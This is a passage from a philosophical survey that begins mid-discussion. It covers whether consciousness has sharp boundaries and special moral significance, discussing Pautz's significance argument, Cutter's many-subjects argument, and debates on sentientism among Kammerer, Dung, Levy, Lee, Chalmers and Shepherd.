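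The outward signs of consciousness don't all change together. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Someone under anaesthetic stops answering questions but might still be dreaming. Loss of response is easy to observe, but it may come before experience ends, or after experience has already become very different.

With patients and infants, researchers therefore look for the brain responses that accompany conscious perception in healthy adults. Sergent and colleagues mention that other teams have found the late, abrupt response in infants and in non-human primates. If it is a reliable marker, these infants consciously perceived some of what they were shown. But researchers chose this marker because it seemed to accompany adults' reports, and infants can't confirm that it also indicates conscious perception in them. *Weak experiences sufficient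 for creating illusory figures* adds that studies of infants and patients looked specifically for all-or-none responses, and suggests that graded ones might be better markers.

Even a perfect marker of consciousness would not by itself show whether experience begins suddenly or gradually as an infant develops. An infant's brain might respond abruptly once a picture is on the screen for long enough, even if its capacity to do so developed slowly over many months. To show a break in development, researchers would have to follow infants as they grew and find that the marker appeared suddenly, along with other changes in what the infants could do.

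### From a switch to a line

Even if better experiments confirmed that ignition is abrupt and always accompanies reports of experience, it might not be the start of experience. In a classic experiment by George Sperling, people who glimpsed a grid of letters felt that they had seen all of them but could name only a few. Ned Block argues that we can experience things without being able to report them or use them in reasoning. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* reviews this dispute. Dehaene and others have challenged Block's view, partly because people can fail to notice large changes in a scene they thought they saw fully. If Block is right, ignition could be when an experience becomes reportable, and the experience itself might have begun earlier and more gradually. The sessions without a task don't rule this out, because the researchers still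 relied on people saying what was on their minds.

A process can also reliably accompany consciousness without being consciousness. An electric kettle clicks off when the water boils, but the click is separate from the boiling and far more sudden than any change in the water. Ignition could be a cause or an effect of experience, and an experiment that only shows the two occurring together can't rule this out.

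A switch in each human brain also doesn't imply a sharp line between species. A mousetrap either snaps shut or stays open, but we could make a row of traps with weaker and weaker springs, ending with one that barely twitches. There need not be a point in the row where the real mousetraps stop. Ignition might likewise be abrupt in humans, less abrupt in lizards and hardly recognizable in snails.

Oddly, a confirmed switch would do most damage to the mildest version of deflationary pluralism, the one about slightly shifted boundaries. In humans, at least, a slightly shifted boundary would either fall in the middle of a jump or group ignited states with very different ones. A switch would do less damage to the claim that no level of description stands out. When ignition happens, particular neurons start firing together and, at the same moment, information becomes available for speech, memory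 and planning. We therefore can't tell from the timing which of these descriptions captures what consciousness is.

A sharp break between conscious and unconscious states in humans would hardly affect Lee's claim about alien minds. When one of his aliens notices a cup, the information may spread through its body as abruptly as it does through a human brain.

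## Does the importance of consciousness count against materialism?

Geoffrey Lee argues that if reductive materialism is true, consciousness is not uniquely significant. Anyone who is sure that consciousness is uniquely significant can accept this conditional and conclude that reductive materialism is false. Pautz defends an argument of this kind in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness* (2017). His argument doesn't appeal to zombies or to an explanatory gap, so type-B materialists can't use their usual reply against it. He claims that their view has absurd results even if that reply succeeds against other arguments.

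### Seeing a colour as tracking it

Suppose Mary, who has never seen any colours, has a vivid hallucination of a purple oval between a blue sphere and a green cube. Nothing in front of her is blue or purple, but she can now know that blue is more like purple than like green, a fact about the colours and not about her brain. Pautz concludes that experience relates us to properties such as colours and shapes, even when nothing around us has them. He calls this the conscious-of relation.

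He thinks it is significant in three ways. It is unlike any relation we have to things we aren't conscious of. It gives us reasons, since someone who seems to see a red thing has a reason to believe one is there. It also makes definite thought easy. A small child who smells spilt perfume can think about that very smell without any theory of what smells are.

A reductive materialist has to identify this relation with a physical one, and Pautz argues that the best candidate is a kind of tracking. On this theory, Mary is conscious of roundness when she is in an internal state that roundness normally causes and that is available for forming beliefs. The theory allows for hallucination, because she can be in that state even when nothing round is there. It excludes thermometers, which track temperature but have no beliefs. It also identifies colours with the ways surfaces reflect light. Fred Dretske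 (1995) and Michael Tye (2000) defended theories like this.

### Rocks inside rocks

Pautz imagines a planet where every object has a smaller object sealed inside it. Black objects contain red ones, grey objects contain reddish-orange ones, and white objects contain green ones. A very fast chemical process links the two colours, so neither can change without the other. Another Mary has lived there all her life. She has only ever been conscious of black, white and grey, and nobody has told her about any other colours.

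When she looks at a black rock, her brain state depends on both colours, because the red inside causes the black outside, which affects her eyes. She therefore has two tracking relations, which Pautz calls tracking-17 (to the black) and tracking-18 (to the red). The numbers are only labels, since nobody knows how to define these relations fully. The two relations differ only in that tracking-18 goes back one more step in the causal chain.

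Suppose that the conscious-of relation is tracking-17. This gives the right result, that Mary is conscious of black and not of red. But it also implies that she has almost the same relation to red, of which she isn't conscious at all. Pautz finds this as absurd as the claim that pure red is very similar to the note middle C. He compares it to a man's claim that his morning headache has gone and that he is now in a nearly identical state which isn't an experience of any kind.

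We can make the problem worse by putting a yellow rock inside the red one. Mary then also tracks yellow, by tracking-19, a relation one step longer than tracking-18. Tracking-18 is exactly as different from tracking-17 as it is from tracking-19. Yet on this theory, tracking-17 is the conscious-of relation, while tracking-18 and tracking-19 have nothing to do with experience.

Pautz states the argument in terms of similarity and avoids naturalness, a notion he distrusts. So a materialist can't answer him by denying that some properties are more natural than others. Pautz also doesn't assume that consciousness must be simple. Some ancient thinkers believed that we see by sending out rays from our eyes. If they had been right, and the rays had been intricate mixtures of particles found nowhere else, the conscious-of relation might have been very complicated and unlike anything else in nature.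 Materialists face a difficulty because real brains have many relations to their surroundings that are similar to one another.

### Too many reasons, or an arbitrary cut-off

If Mary sees black, grey and white objects side by side, she has a reason to believe that black is more like grey than like white. A materialist who identifies the conscious-of relation with tracking-17 has to say that tracking-17 gives her this reason. We can then ask whether tracking-18 also gives her reasons.

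If consciousness gives us a reason but a relation almost like it doesn't, then whether we have a reason depends on a tiny difference between the two relations. Pautz objects that states very similar in themselves must have similar significance. Nobody would say that a certain degree of pain gives us a reason to want it to stop but that a very slightly different degree doesn't.

If tracking-18 does give her reasons, Mary has as good a reason to believe that red is more like reddish-orange than like green, although she has never seen or heard of these colours. She gains no new reason to believe this when somebody cracks the rocks open and she sees red.

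A deflationary pluralist would presumably say that tracking-18 gives Mary reasons. Pautz uses her case against Geoffrey Lee, pointing out that Lee only compares different beings, such as a human and an unconscious robot. We may be willing to believe that a robot has good reasons we can't appreciate from the inside, but it is harder to believe that Mary has reasons for opinions about red when she learns nothing about red from her experience.

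This objection is serious, but a pluralist can answer it using a detail of Pautz's own definitions. Mary's beliefs are also brain states, and they track the inner colours in the same roundabout way as her experiences do. So the brain state that is her belief about black, grey and white is also related, by one more causal step, to red, reddish-orange and green. Her supposed extra reason would support only this state, which she is already in, and no further opinion that she could put into words. When the rocks crack open, red light puts her brain into a new state, and nothing she believed prepares her to recognize it. The pluralist can therefore explain why she seems to learn something. Pautz could still insist that Mary's relations to black and red are nothing like each other, whatever we say about her reasons.

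### Black or red?

So far we have let the materialist choose tracking-17, but it is unclear what could make this the right choice. People on the planet use "conscious of" in ways that fit both relations equally well, and neither relation seems more natural. The same problem arose with the word "wick", but here it affects what a person's experience is like. If "conscious of" is indeterminate between the two relations, then on the supervaluationist theory it is true that Mary is conscious of either black or red, but there is no fact about which. Pautz thinks we can rule this out at once, because there must be a fact about how the rock looks to her.

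Pautz also constructs a case with no outer or inner colour, so that a principle that always favours the outer colour can't settle it. A third Mary has parents from different planets. In her father's species, blue things normally caused a certain brain state. In her mother's species, the same state normally occurred when people looked at their yellow sky through a giant lens that made the light from it blue. The family now lives where nothing is blue or gives off blue light. One day Mary's brain spontaneously goes into this state and she vividly hallucinates a colour. On a tracking theory, the colour depends on what the state tracked in the past, which was blue in her father's species and yellow in her mother's. So it seems indeterminate whether her hallucination is bluish or yellowish, and Pautz thinks this is incoherent.

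Cian Dorr suggested to Pautz that such indeterminacy might not be so absurd, because nothing strange is left over once we have described the physical facts. Pautz replies that redescribing the facts doesn't make the conclusion less absurd. Alternatively, a materialist could say that the conscious-of relation is one exact physical relation, which happens to favour Mary's mother. But then the relations of thinking about a colour and referring to one with a word would have to match that relation exactly, or she might be conscious of one property and think about another. Pautz finds this system of lucky coincidences unbelievable.

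Many materialists would reject the tracking theory. Ned Block and David Papineau think that the qualities we notice in experience are properties of our brains, so on their view, what Mary's hallucination is like doesn't depend on her ancestors. Pautz replies that roundness isn't a property of our brains, and that the child who smells perfume raises a similar problem for every materialist. Her thought about the smell depends both on a chemical in the air and on a pattern in her brain, and he asks what physical fact could make it a thought about one and not the other. This is a fair question about thought, but a materialist like Block could hold that the child's brain determines how the perfume smells to her, even if what her thought refers to is partly a matter of interpretation. So Pautz's cases count more against tracking theories than against reductive materialism in general.

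### How could Mary know?

A deflationary pluralist can also question how we know that nothing is like the conscious-of relation. Pautz asks us to imagine being Mary and see that her relation to black is nothing like her relation to red. But Geoffrey Lee thinks that if materialism is true, we can judge the significance of experience better from the outside than by having it. Relying on Mary's point of view seems to assume that Lee is wrong.

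In slides for a talk, Pautz replies that we know many truths of this kind without any mysterious faculty. We know that an experience of red must resemble an experience of reddish-orange, that nothing is much like a colour except another colour, and that it couldn't be indeterminate whether something is a tadpole or a meteorite. He could add that a premise isn't illegitimate just because an opponent rejects it, since otherwise nobody could argue against any view. He also thinks the case for reductive materialism is fairly weak, because it rests mainly on the view's simplicity.

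In these examples, unlike in Mary's case, we know about both of the things we are comparing. We know what red and reddish-orange are like, and we know a good deal about tadpoles and meteorites. Mary is aware of her relation to black, but she isn't aware of her other relation at all. She may therefore notice nothing like her awareness of black even if there is something like it. A man can feel his heart beating and can't feel his spleen, but this doesn't tell him how similar the two organs are. Mary can be certain that she is conscious of black and not of red, and a pluralist agrees. The claim that the two relations are utterly different is stronger, and it is reasonable to be less certain of it.

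### Experience without a definition

On Pautz's own view, the conscious-of relation can't be defined in other terms. Which properties a person is conscious of depends only on her brain, so a brain in empty space could be conscious of shapes and colours it had never tracked. Pautz also believes that colours aren't ways of reflecting light and that physical objects don't have the colours we see.

Pautz uses this view to explain all three kinds of significance. If the relation isn't one of many tracking relations, it can be completely unlike them. It can then provide reasons when they provide none, because the large difference in significance would match a large difference in nature. Finally, he thinks that belief by its nature responds to reasons. The child has a reason to believe that a certain smell is present, so her thought is about that smell and not about a chemical or a pattern in her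 brain.

This view sounds like dualism, and Pautz is open to dualism, but he thinks a materialist could also accept the view. She would have to say that brain states ground facts about experience, meaning that those facts hold because of the brain states and couldn't have been different while the brain stayed the same. Zombies would then be impossible. Pautz compares this position to Derek Parfit's view that reasons can't be defined in non-normative terms but still depend on ordinary facts, as when we have a reason not to do something because it would hurt someone. Pautz's *A Simple View of Consciousness* makes the same point with G. E. Moore's view that goodness is indefinable but a thing's natural features necessarily determine whether it is good.

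This view makes the theory more complicated. If water is H2O, we don't need a further law to connect the two. But if experience is something distinct that brain states ground, we need laws linking brain states to the experiences they ground. Pautz admits that these laws add as much complexity as a dualist's would. He also mentions the awkward question of when properties that we can't define in basic physical terms began to appear, since there were presumably none just after the big bang. He accepts the extra complexity because he thinks the alternatives can't account for what we know about experience.

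### A brain and the same brain minus one neuron

Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, also argues that materialism conflicts with something obvious, but he doesn't rely on the tracking theory. His target is wider than Pautz's, since it includes the view that brain states ground experience without defining it. One version of his argument concerns the part of your brain that consists of everything except one neuron:

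1. There is exactly one conscious being in your chair, and it is you.
2. You are not your brain minus one neuron.
3. If physicalism is true, your brain minus one neuron is conscious.
4. So physicalism is false.

To support the third step, Cutter imagines a brain in a vat that has one neuron fewer than yours. A computer stimulates it so that everything inside it happens just as it does in the rest of your brain. Something in the vat is presumably having experiences. If physicalism is true, there is no soul to have them, so the brain must be having them. But the part of your own brain that includes every neuron except the missing one is exactly like this brain on the inside. If consciousness depends only on what goes on inside a thing, that part is conscious too. The same is true whichever neuron is left out, so your 86 billion neurons give about 86 billion extra subjects. Leaving out two neurons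 at a time gives about 3.7 × 10^21 more.

Theodore Sider answers that a house minus one window isn't a second house, although it would be one if it stood alone, because a house can't be part of a larger house. Perhaps, in the same way, nothing counts as conscious if it is part of a larger thing with the same kind of organization. Cutter accepts this kind of answer for houses and tables, since nothing matters to a table, but he calls it "a wretched subterfuge" for consciousness. If you are in agony, your brain minus one neuron is in a state just like agony, and being part of something bigger doesn't make that state any less bad for it. So physicalists can deny that there are many conscious subjects in the chair, but they must then accept that many things there are in a state very like consciousness, and that this state matters about as much.

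A physicalist could also deny that your brain minus one neuron exists. Peter van Inwagen thinks that the only material things are living organisms and the simplest particles. Cutter concedes that this would probably block all versions of his argument, but finds it too hard to believe that there are no brains or tables.

A deflationary pluralist can say that the extra beings in the chair are quasi-conscious. Cutter considers Lee's view in a footnote and objects that it would overturn ordinary morality. Suppose two people are in equal pain and we can help only one. If one of them has 10 per cent more neurons, she contains 10 per cent more brains-minus-one, 21 per cent more brains-minus-two, and more than two and a half times as many brains-minus-ten. If we ought to relieve the pain of the greater number, we should help the person with the bigger brain. Many people also think that I needn't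 let myself be tortured to save two others, though perhaps I should to save a million. If every person contains billions of sufferers, it is no longer clear when that threshold has been reached.

Cutter thinks our most basic moral beliefs can give us some reason to prefer one picture of the world over another. It may seem odd to argue from morality to what exists, and he agrees that whether recycling helps the environment doesn't depend on whether we think we ought to recycle.

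The pluralist's best reply is that we shouldn't add up the moral importance of these overlapping beings. A shopkeeper who sells a kilo of cheese doesn't also charge for every piece of it that is one crumb smaller. Each of these pieces is worth nearly as much as the whole, but we don't add their values together, because they are almost the same cheese. Similarly, the pluralist could count the agony of all these beings only once. Cutter considers the suggestion that they share a single pain and that only the number of pains matters. He objects that this treats beings as mere containers for experiences, and that it would surely be worse if a second person had to feel the same pain. But we naturally imagine this second person as a separate human being, not as somebody who shares all but one of the first person's neurons. Still, the pluralist needs some rule for when overlapping beings count separately,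 since conjoined twins who shared some brain tissue would surely count as two.

### Where would the laws put the line?

Dualists can try to avoid Cutter's problem by proposing suitable laws. Those who think that each of us has an immaterial subject can say that all the overlapping brains in the chair contribute to just one subject's experience. Those who think that experience is an extra property of a physical thing can say that the laws give it only to the largest suitable thing. But it is unclear which atoms belong to a human body, so there are many candidates that differ by a few atoms. Cutter suggests that the laws might give experience to one of them at random.

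That candidate could then be in agony while another, almost exactly like it, felt nothing. Cutter thinks dualists can accept this because small causes sometimes have large effects, as when one more straw breaks a camel's back. But the difference between a healthy camel and one with a shattered spine couldn't consist of just one straw. In his view, a physicalist has to accept that the difference between agony and feeling nothing can consist of something similarly small.

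Dualism can therefore make the line between conscious beings and others deep, but the line may still be in an arbitrary place. If the laws attach experience to every nervous system that shares information to at least a certain degree, a lobster just above the threshold would have experiences and a crayfish just below it would have none. The difference between them would be enormous, but there might be no explanation of why the threshold isn't slightly lower.

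Pautz raises a similar objection to other non-reductive views, on which a minute physical difference determines what we are conscious of. He expects his own view to do better because he believes there is a profound, still undiscovered physical difference between the brain states that realize consciousness and those that don't. Some of his evidence comes from pain. When one person's pain is twice as great as another's, the bodily disturbance may be much less than twice as great, while neurons in the relevant parts of the brain fire about twice as fast. This suggests that orderly laws connect brains with experiences, but it doesn't show a break between conscious and nonconscious states, because pain could fade away smoothly as the firing slowed. If scientists did find a profound break, reductive materialists could also use it to explain why the line is where it is.

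Even if experience is a basic feature of the world, it need not be the only one of its kind, just as mass and charge are both basic features in physics. Pautz admits in a note that robots might have some other indefinable relation to things, very similar to the conscious-of relation but not a form of experience. His view allows him to deny that such a relation is possible, but doesn't rule it out. A dualist could be a deflationary pluralist about aliens if the aliens had a basic feature of their own that mattered as much as experience.

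Russellian monists think physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself. They suggest its hidden nature is experience, or what experience is made of. Cutter thinks his argument applies especially strongly to the versions that count as physicalist. Your brain minus one neuron has the same hidden nature as the matching brain in the vat. People who hold these views also tend to believe that being in pain depends only on what a thing is like in itself, so they can't easily use Sider's answer.

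If the hidden nature of every particle is experience, panpsychism is true, and there is no line between things with experience and things without it. Panpsychists may still want a line between beings with a unified mind, such as lobsters, and mere collections of particles, such as tables. But if a lobster's experience consists of the experiences of its particles in a certain arrangement, having a unified mind is a complex property, and there are many very similar properties. Lee's outside observer could then ask why it should be more significant than the others. Panpsychists could reply that a basic law creates a new subject whenever particles are arranged in the right way, but then, like dualists, they would have to explain why that arrangement creates a subject and one with a particle fewer doesn't.

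## Does consciousness still decide who matters morally?

Most people who wonder whether lobsters are conscious want to know how to treat them. Sentientists think the two questions are closely connected because they hold that only beings capable of conscious experience have moral status. Some sentientists hold the narrower view that only beings capable of pleasure or suffering have it.

The case for sentientism rests largely on comparisons like this one. Suppose a woman and a zombie each shut a finger in a car door. Both yell, pull the hand free and ask for ice. Something bad has happened to the woman, but most people would say that nothing bad has happened to the zombie, because it feels no pain. The only difference between the injuries seems to be that the woman's hurts, so the feeling seems to be what makes her injury matter.

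François Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience* gives a more everyday example. During an operation under anaesthetic, a patient's brain may still enter the unconscious states that are most like pain. We might find this interesting, but we wouldn't do much to prevent it. The zombie case is a cleaner test, because the anaesthetised patient isn't struggling, making plans or forming memories, so her brain states also have far fewer of pain's usual effects.

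Geoffrey Lee thinks we treat a person in pain so differently from a zombie because we believe that her pain and the zombie's state are utterly different in nature. If reductive materialism is true, an exact physical duplicate of her would also be in pain, so the zombie must have different insides, perhaps made of silicon. Its state is then another complex physical state that does what pain does. Anyone who doubts that this state is so different from pain loses the usual reason for thinking that only pain is bad.

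Losing this reason doesn't show that the zombie's state is bad. Suppose a collector values one painting far more than another because he believes only the first is by Vermeer. When he learns they came from the same workshop, he has to reconsider how he values them, but he doesn't yet know whether to value the second more or the first less.

Someone might object that small natural differences often make large moral ones. For example, a signature is only a little ink, but it can leave one man owing a fortune and his neighbour owing nothing. We can explain that difference because people have agreed to treat signatures as binding, whereas the badness of pain doesn't depend on an agreement.

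### Magic bullets

In his 2022 article, Kammerer argues that if materialism is true, consciousness probably has no special importance for questions about what is good or how we should act. He says that people treat sentience, the capacity for conscious experience, as a "magic bullet" (a phrase he takes from Peter Carruthers) that settles by itself which creatures have a higher moral status. They also treat it as a black box, because they expect it to settle this without knowing what it is. He compares sentience to the will of God. People agreed that they had to obey God's will but disagreed about what it was, so they replaced a moral question with one that looked purely factual.

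Kammerer assumes that the mind is material and that introspection misrepresents experience, making pain seem simple, non-physical and immediately known. He is an illusionist, so he thinks consciousness doesn't exist and therefore can't give anyone moral status. But he also has two arguments addressed to materialists who think consciousness is real.

He calls one of them the argument from indeterminacy:

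1. If consciousness is a material process that we pick out by introspection, there will often be no fact about whether a creature very different from us has it.
2. Moral status can't be indeterminate in this way.
3. So consciousness can't be what gives creatures their moral status.

The step about moral status is weaker than the first step, which says that the word "consciousness" could refer equally well to a state of our neurons or to what that state does. Kammerer's main reason for the step about moral status is that we would otherwise have to make arbitrary moral decisions, and he admits that a full defence would take much more space. But many things matter a great deal without having exact boundaries. It matters whether someone is dead, for example, even though there may be no exact moment of death, because breathing, heartbeat and brain activity can stop at different times.

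Kammerer's argument from justification seems better. Most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing wrong with slavery in itself, and some of our own moral beliefs may be just as mistaken. But we are unusually sure that pain is bad, because we seem to need only to attend to it to see that it is. Kammerer asks why we should trust introspection so much about what pain is worth if it is wrong about what pain is. Even if scientists found a single natural property that was present whenever we had experiences and absent otherwise, we would still need a reason to think it was especially valuable, since it would be nothing like what we thought we had found by introspection.

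He claims only that this makes our belief that pain is bad open to doubt in the way that other moral beliefs are, not that pain isn't bad. Even this may go too far, because an error about the nature of something doesn't automatically affect everything else we believe about it. People who believed that the sun moved round the earth were wrong about what a sunrise was, but they were right that it got light in the morning.

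### Dung's defence and the man called Bob

Leonard Dung defended the importance of sentience in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*. Kammerer (2024) sets out Dung's argument in *Sentientism still under threat* and claims it has three flaws.

According to Kammerer, Dung accepts that widespread indeterminacy would be a serious problem but denies that we should expect it. Our concept of consciousness may include shared beliefs about how conscious beings function, such as that a creature that reports an object is usually conscious of it. These beliefs might be enough to single out one natural property. Dung adds that our concept includes the idea that consciousness isn't widely indeterminate, which should also help determine what the word refers to.

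On justification, Dung points out that introspection can be wrong about what pain is and still reliably distinguish pain from the smell of hot chocolate. The judgement that pain is bad doesn't imply that pain is non-physical, so Dung thinks we should count that judgement among the things introspection gets right.

Kammerer first objects that Dung's claim is weaker than the one Kammerer had attacked. Dung argues only that consciousness sometimes contributes, in its own right, to value or moral status. Kammerer's target, which he now calls distinctive sentientism, was the claim that consciousness contributes far more than the most similar non-conscious states do. He compares distinctive sentientism to sexism. Being a human male may well contribute to someone's having rights, but men don't have rights that women lack.

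Kammerer is right that these claims are different. The difference matters because a deflationary pluralist can accept Dung's claim and reject distinctive sentientism. But it also makes Kammerer's conclusion look less dramatic. A country that stops giving men special rights doesn't take away men's rights. Similarly, if only distinctive sentientism is false, then rather than an ethics without sentience, we need one in which sentience isn't the only thing with this kind of importance.

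He also thinks Dung fails to remove the indeterminacy. Suppose Kammerer often meets a man who calls himself Bob, but "Bob" is a pair of identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who take turns. His concept of Bob includes the idea that Bob is one person, but this doesn't make the concept refer to Elias rather than Ernest. Our shared beliefs about consciousness don't single out one property either, because some of them conflict. Many people feel sure that Block's billion people with radios would have no experiences as a group, which suggests consciousness depends on neurons. But many also feel sure that they would stay conscious if silicon chips gradually replaced their neurons, which suggests consciousness doesn't depend on neurons.

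The twins are a good answer to Dung's idea that a concept can secure its own determinacy. But whether there are two equally good candidates for consciousness depends partly on how brains work, so Kammerer can claim only that indeterminacy is likely. It also isn't clear why Dung should grant that widespread indeterminacy would make consciousness unimportant, since the example of death suggests otherwise.

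The remaining complaint concerns introspection, and Kammerer supports it in several ways. The belief that pain is bad seemed to be beyond doubt, and even a few errors in introspection can damage a claim to certainty. Similarly, finding a mistake in the Bible matters much more to someone who thinks it infallible than to someone who thinks it contains some historical truth. The value of pain may also have seemed so certain because we seemed to know pain immediately, which is one of introspection's errors. Finally, judging that pain has a special value that no unconscious state has is like judging that pain is non-physical, since both judgments set it apart from everything non-conscious.

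Kammerer admits that people could keep arguing about which other judgements this one most resembles, and that he doesn't know how much of our justification is left. But his case against distinctive sentientism doesn't depend on a general distrust of introspection. A man with toothache has excellent evidence that it is bad, but no comparable evidence about the state that plays the same role in a zombie, because he has never been in that state. So the exchange casts considerable doubt on the comparison between conscious and similar states, and much less on the belief that pain is bad.

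### Wanting it to stop

If sentience doesn't decide who matters morally, something else may, and Kammerer suggests desire. On this view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, sometimes desperately, and it doesn't. We can define a desire by what it does, without relying on introspection, so Kammerer thinks there will be a fact about which creatures have desires.

Kammerer doesn't expect desire to replace consciousness as the single test of who matters morally. Desires vary widely in sophistication. Some researchers think even bacteria value things in a very basic way, while a person can care about something and also want to go on caring about it. He thinks desires matter more as they become more sophisticated, and that we should keep revising our categories as we learn more about different minds. He also rejects Carruthers's assurance that people who care about animals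 can carry on as before. We cared about animal pain partly because we felt certain that our own pain is bad, and Kammerer thinks we can't go on relying on that certainty.

Desire may be no more determinate than consciousness. A bacterium that swims towards sugar does some of what a hungry person does, but we can't tell from a functional definition of desire whether it wants the sugar unless the definition includes an exact threshold. Kammerer sensibly responds by giving simple desires a little moral weight and complex ones a lot. But a sentientist could likewise give a creature's states more weight the more closely they resemble conscious ones.

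### Giraffes, mice and Donald

Neil Levy also thinks that functional properties could account for most of what matters morally about a being. In *Consciousness Ain't All That* (2024), he reports that his pains can be intense, but that his other experiences seem neither especially rich nor intense. He worries, only half seriously, that if moral status depended on how rich one's experiences were, it might be less wrong to kill him than to kill a kitten.

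His opponents rely on a thought experiment by Charles Siewert. In Uriah Kriegel's version, God offers to make you achieve everything you desire if you undergo a "phenolectomy", after which you would think and act as before but experience nothing. Kriegel says that this life would have no value for him, and that he would just as soon have God destroy him and replace him with a duplicate. Kriegel's chapter and one by Chalmers, discussed below, are due to appear in Geoffrey Lee and Adam Pautz's *The Importance of Being Conscious*.

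Levy doubts that this intuition tells us much about value. Homer's heroes are often said to have prized lasting glory above life, so they might have accepted God's offer for their own sakes. But he concedes that the heroes could have valued consciousness as highly as Kriegel does and still valued glory more.

Levy does better when he examines philosophers' reasons for thinking consciousness special. Some say we owe people respect because their experiences are private. Levy replies that his thoughts about giraffes are just as private as his experience of red, whether or not those thoughts feel like anything. They are private because they are access conscious, Block's term for information a person can use in reasoning, speech and action. Gwen Bradford imagines a prisoner who wants his children to flourish, and says he is much better off if he is aware that they do. Levy points out that this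 awareness gives the prisoner information, which an unconscious being could have too.

Siewert suggests that people make their words their own only if they experience themselves as endorsing them. Levy asks us to imagine Donald, whose phenomenal consciousness comes and goes while the rest of his mind works normally. Donald makes several racist remarks and stands by all of them. It would be absurd to blame him only for the remarks he made while phenomenally conscious.

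This seems right about blame, but harm is different. Suppose a dentist drills Donald's tooth without an anaesthetic during one of the gaps. Many people who would blame Donald for what he says in a gap would still think the drilling matters much less than if he felt it. Levy's examples show that several familiar arguments fail to single out experience, but they don't show that the functional properties would matter just as much without it.

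Levy also argues that consciousness can't explain why some creatures matter more than others. Some philosophers say that consciousness makes a being inviolable, meaning that we may not sacrifice it to benefit others. Mice are almost certainly conscious, so on this view we may not trap them to protect the grain that people depend on. If moral status instead increased with the richness of experience, the mantis shrimp might have higher status than we do, since its eyes have at least twelve kinds of light receptor and ours have three. Levy thinks that complex thought must also contribute to moral status. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that thought gives any status to a being with no experience. Consciousness might be necessary for having any moral status, while other abilities determine how much a being matters.

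The disagreement is starkest over Shelly Kagan's case of a scientist who is about to cut open a small robot from another planet to see how it works, while the robot's mother begs the scientist to let it go. Kagan has no doubt that continuing would be wrong, even though neither robot is sentient. Kriegel thinks that anyone who agrees with Kagan is seriously confused. Levy suspects that we would wrong the small robot almost as much as we would wrong a human child. He allows that consciousness may be enough for moral status and may contribute a great deal to some of the things that make life worth living, but he doubts that it is the main basis of moral status.

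### Is sentientism a prejudice?

Peter Singer argues that people who favour human interests over the equal interests of other animals are prejudiced, much as racists are. Kagan replies that Singer has a similar bias, since he counts the interests of sentient beings and ignores those of everything else.

Andrew Y. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, argues that speciesism and sentientism aren't alike. Singer's argument against speciesism uses the principle that equal interests matter equally, where a being's interests are whatever makes it better or worse off. If a human and an octopus have pains that are equally bad for them, someone who gives the human's pain more weight breaks this principle. A sentientist would break it too if unconscious beings had equal interests and she gave those interests less weight. But Lee observes that some non-human animals clearly have interests, in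 the sense that almost everyone accepts that they do, whereas nothing unconscious clearly has them. Only a minority think that plants or corporations can be better or worse off.

He concludes that sentientism is the claim that consciousness is what makes a being capable of having interests at all, not a view about whose interests count for more. He went on to defend this claim in 2025. It is stronger than the claim that only conscious beings have interests. Presumably no quark has interests, but nobody thinks that not being a quark is what makes a being matter.

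This is a good answer to the charge of prejudice, though he says he hasn't shown that sentientism is true. It is less of a worry for a deflationary pluralist. When people agree that unconscious things have no clear interests, they are probably thinking of cars and cabbages. Hardly anyone has considered Geoffrey Lee's aliens, who protect their injuries, remember what caused them and work hard to avoid them. Even if it is unclear whether these aliens have interests, that isn't a reason to conclude that they have none.

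### Vulcans

Sentientists also disagree about which experiences count. Jeremy Bentham and Singer emphasize suffering and enjoyment. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, argues that consciousness is probably necessary for moral status but that the capacity for pleasure and suffering isn't.

To support the claim that consciousness is necessary for moral status, he imagines a runaway trolley that will hit either one conscious human or five zombies. He would save the human, and takes this to suggest that zombies at least matter much less than we do. But he finds it hard to say what to do if the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, because zombies might matter after all, and with so many of them even a small chance of this is enough. He also allows that intelligence and agency could give zombies some moral status, which some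 people believe trees have too.

The first choice may appeal to us partly because the word "zombie" makes us imagine that there is nothing inside. A materialist could add that the five victims have silicon brains and that each, facing the trolley, is in a complicated inner state that does what terror does in us. Some people would still save the human, but the choice feels less obvious.

Chalmers's argument about pleasure and suffering uses philosophical Vulcans, more extreme versions of the unemotional Vulcans in *Star Trek*. They consciously see, think and act, but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They might still work hard to advance science or help their families, because they judge these things important. Chalmers thinks it would be "monstrous" to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that killing one is about as bad as killing a human.

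He supports this by considering people whose joys and sorrows are extremely faint. If they matter about as much as everyone else, it is hard to see how the tiny step from faint feelings to none could make a huge moral difference. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than others, which Chalmers finds obviously false.

A materialist could use the same reasoning against Chalmers. If a tiny difference in feeling can't make a huge moral difference, it is hard to see how a tiny physical difference between a barely conscious creature and one that falls just short of consciousness could do so. Chalmers can reply that the difference between having experience and lacking it is never tiny, but it isn't obvious that a reductive materialist can say the same.

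The philosopher David DeGrazia disagrees about beings like Vulcans. He imagines angels who are conscious and do what is right but feel nothing when they succeed or fail. He thinks they have no moral status, because they don't care about anything and so have nothing at stake. Chalmers replies that Vulcans do want things. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and think different brain systems produce them, so a being could pursue a goal without enjoying it.

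A zombie could presumably pursue goals in this sense too. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, argues that anyone who gives Vulcans moral status will therefore find it hard to deny it to zombies. He thinks that having some experience or other isn't enough to make a Vulcan matter morally, because it wouldn't be enough for a creature that experienced only a faint brightness. Adding more experiences that have no value by themselves doesn't obviously make a creature matter either. Chalmers is less sure about the creature that experiences only brightness, and is somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status.

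Shepherd thinks the best answer is that experience puts Vulcans in direct contact with valuable things. But a zombie could be in contact with them in other ways, such as by knowing that friendship is worth having and arranging its life accordingly. Saying that Vulcans matter because they are agents with plans wouldn't set them apart from zombies, who also have plans. Smithies would object that nothing can reason or know things without consciousness. Shepherd replies that people have unconscious beliefs and intentions that play a rational part in what they think and do.

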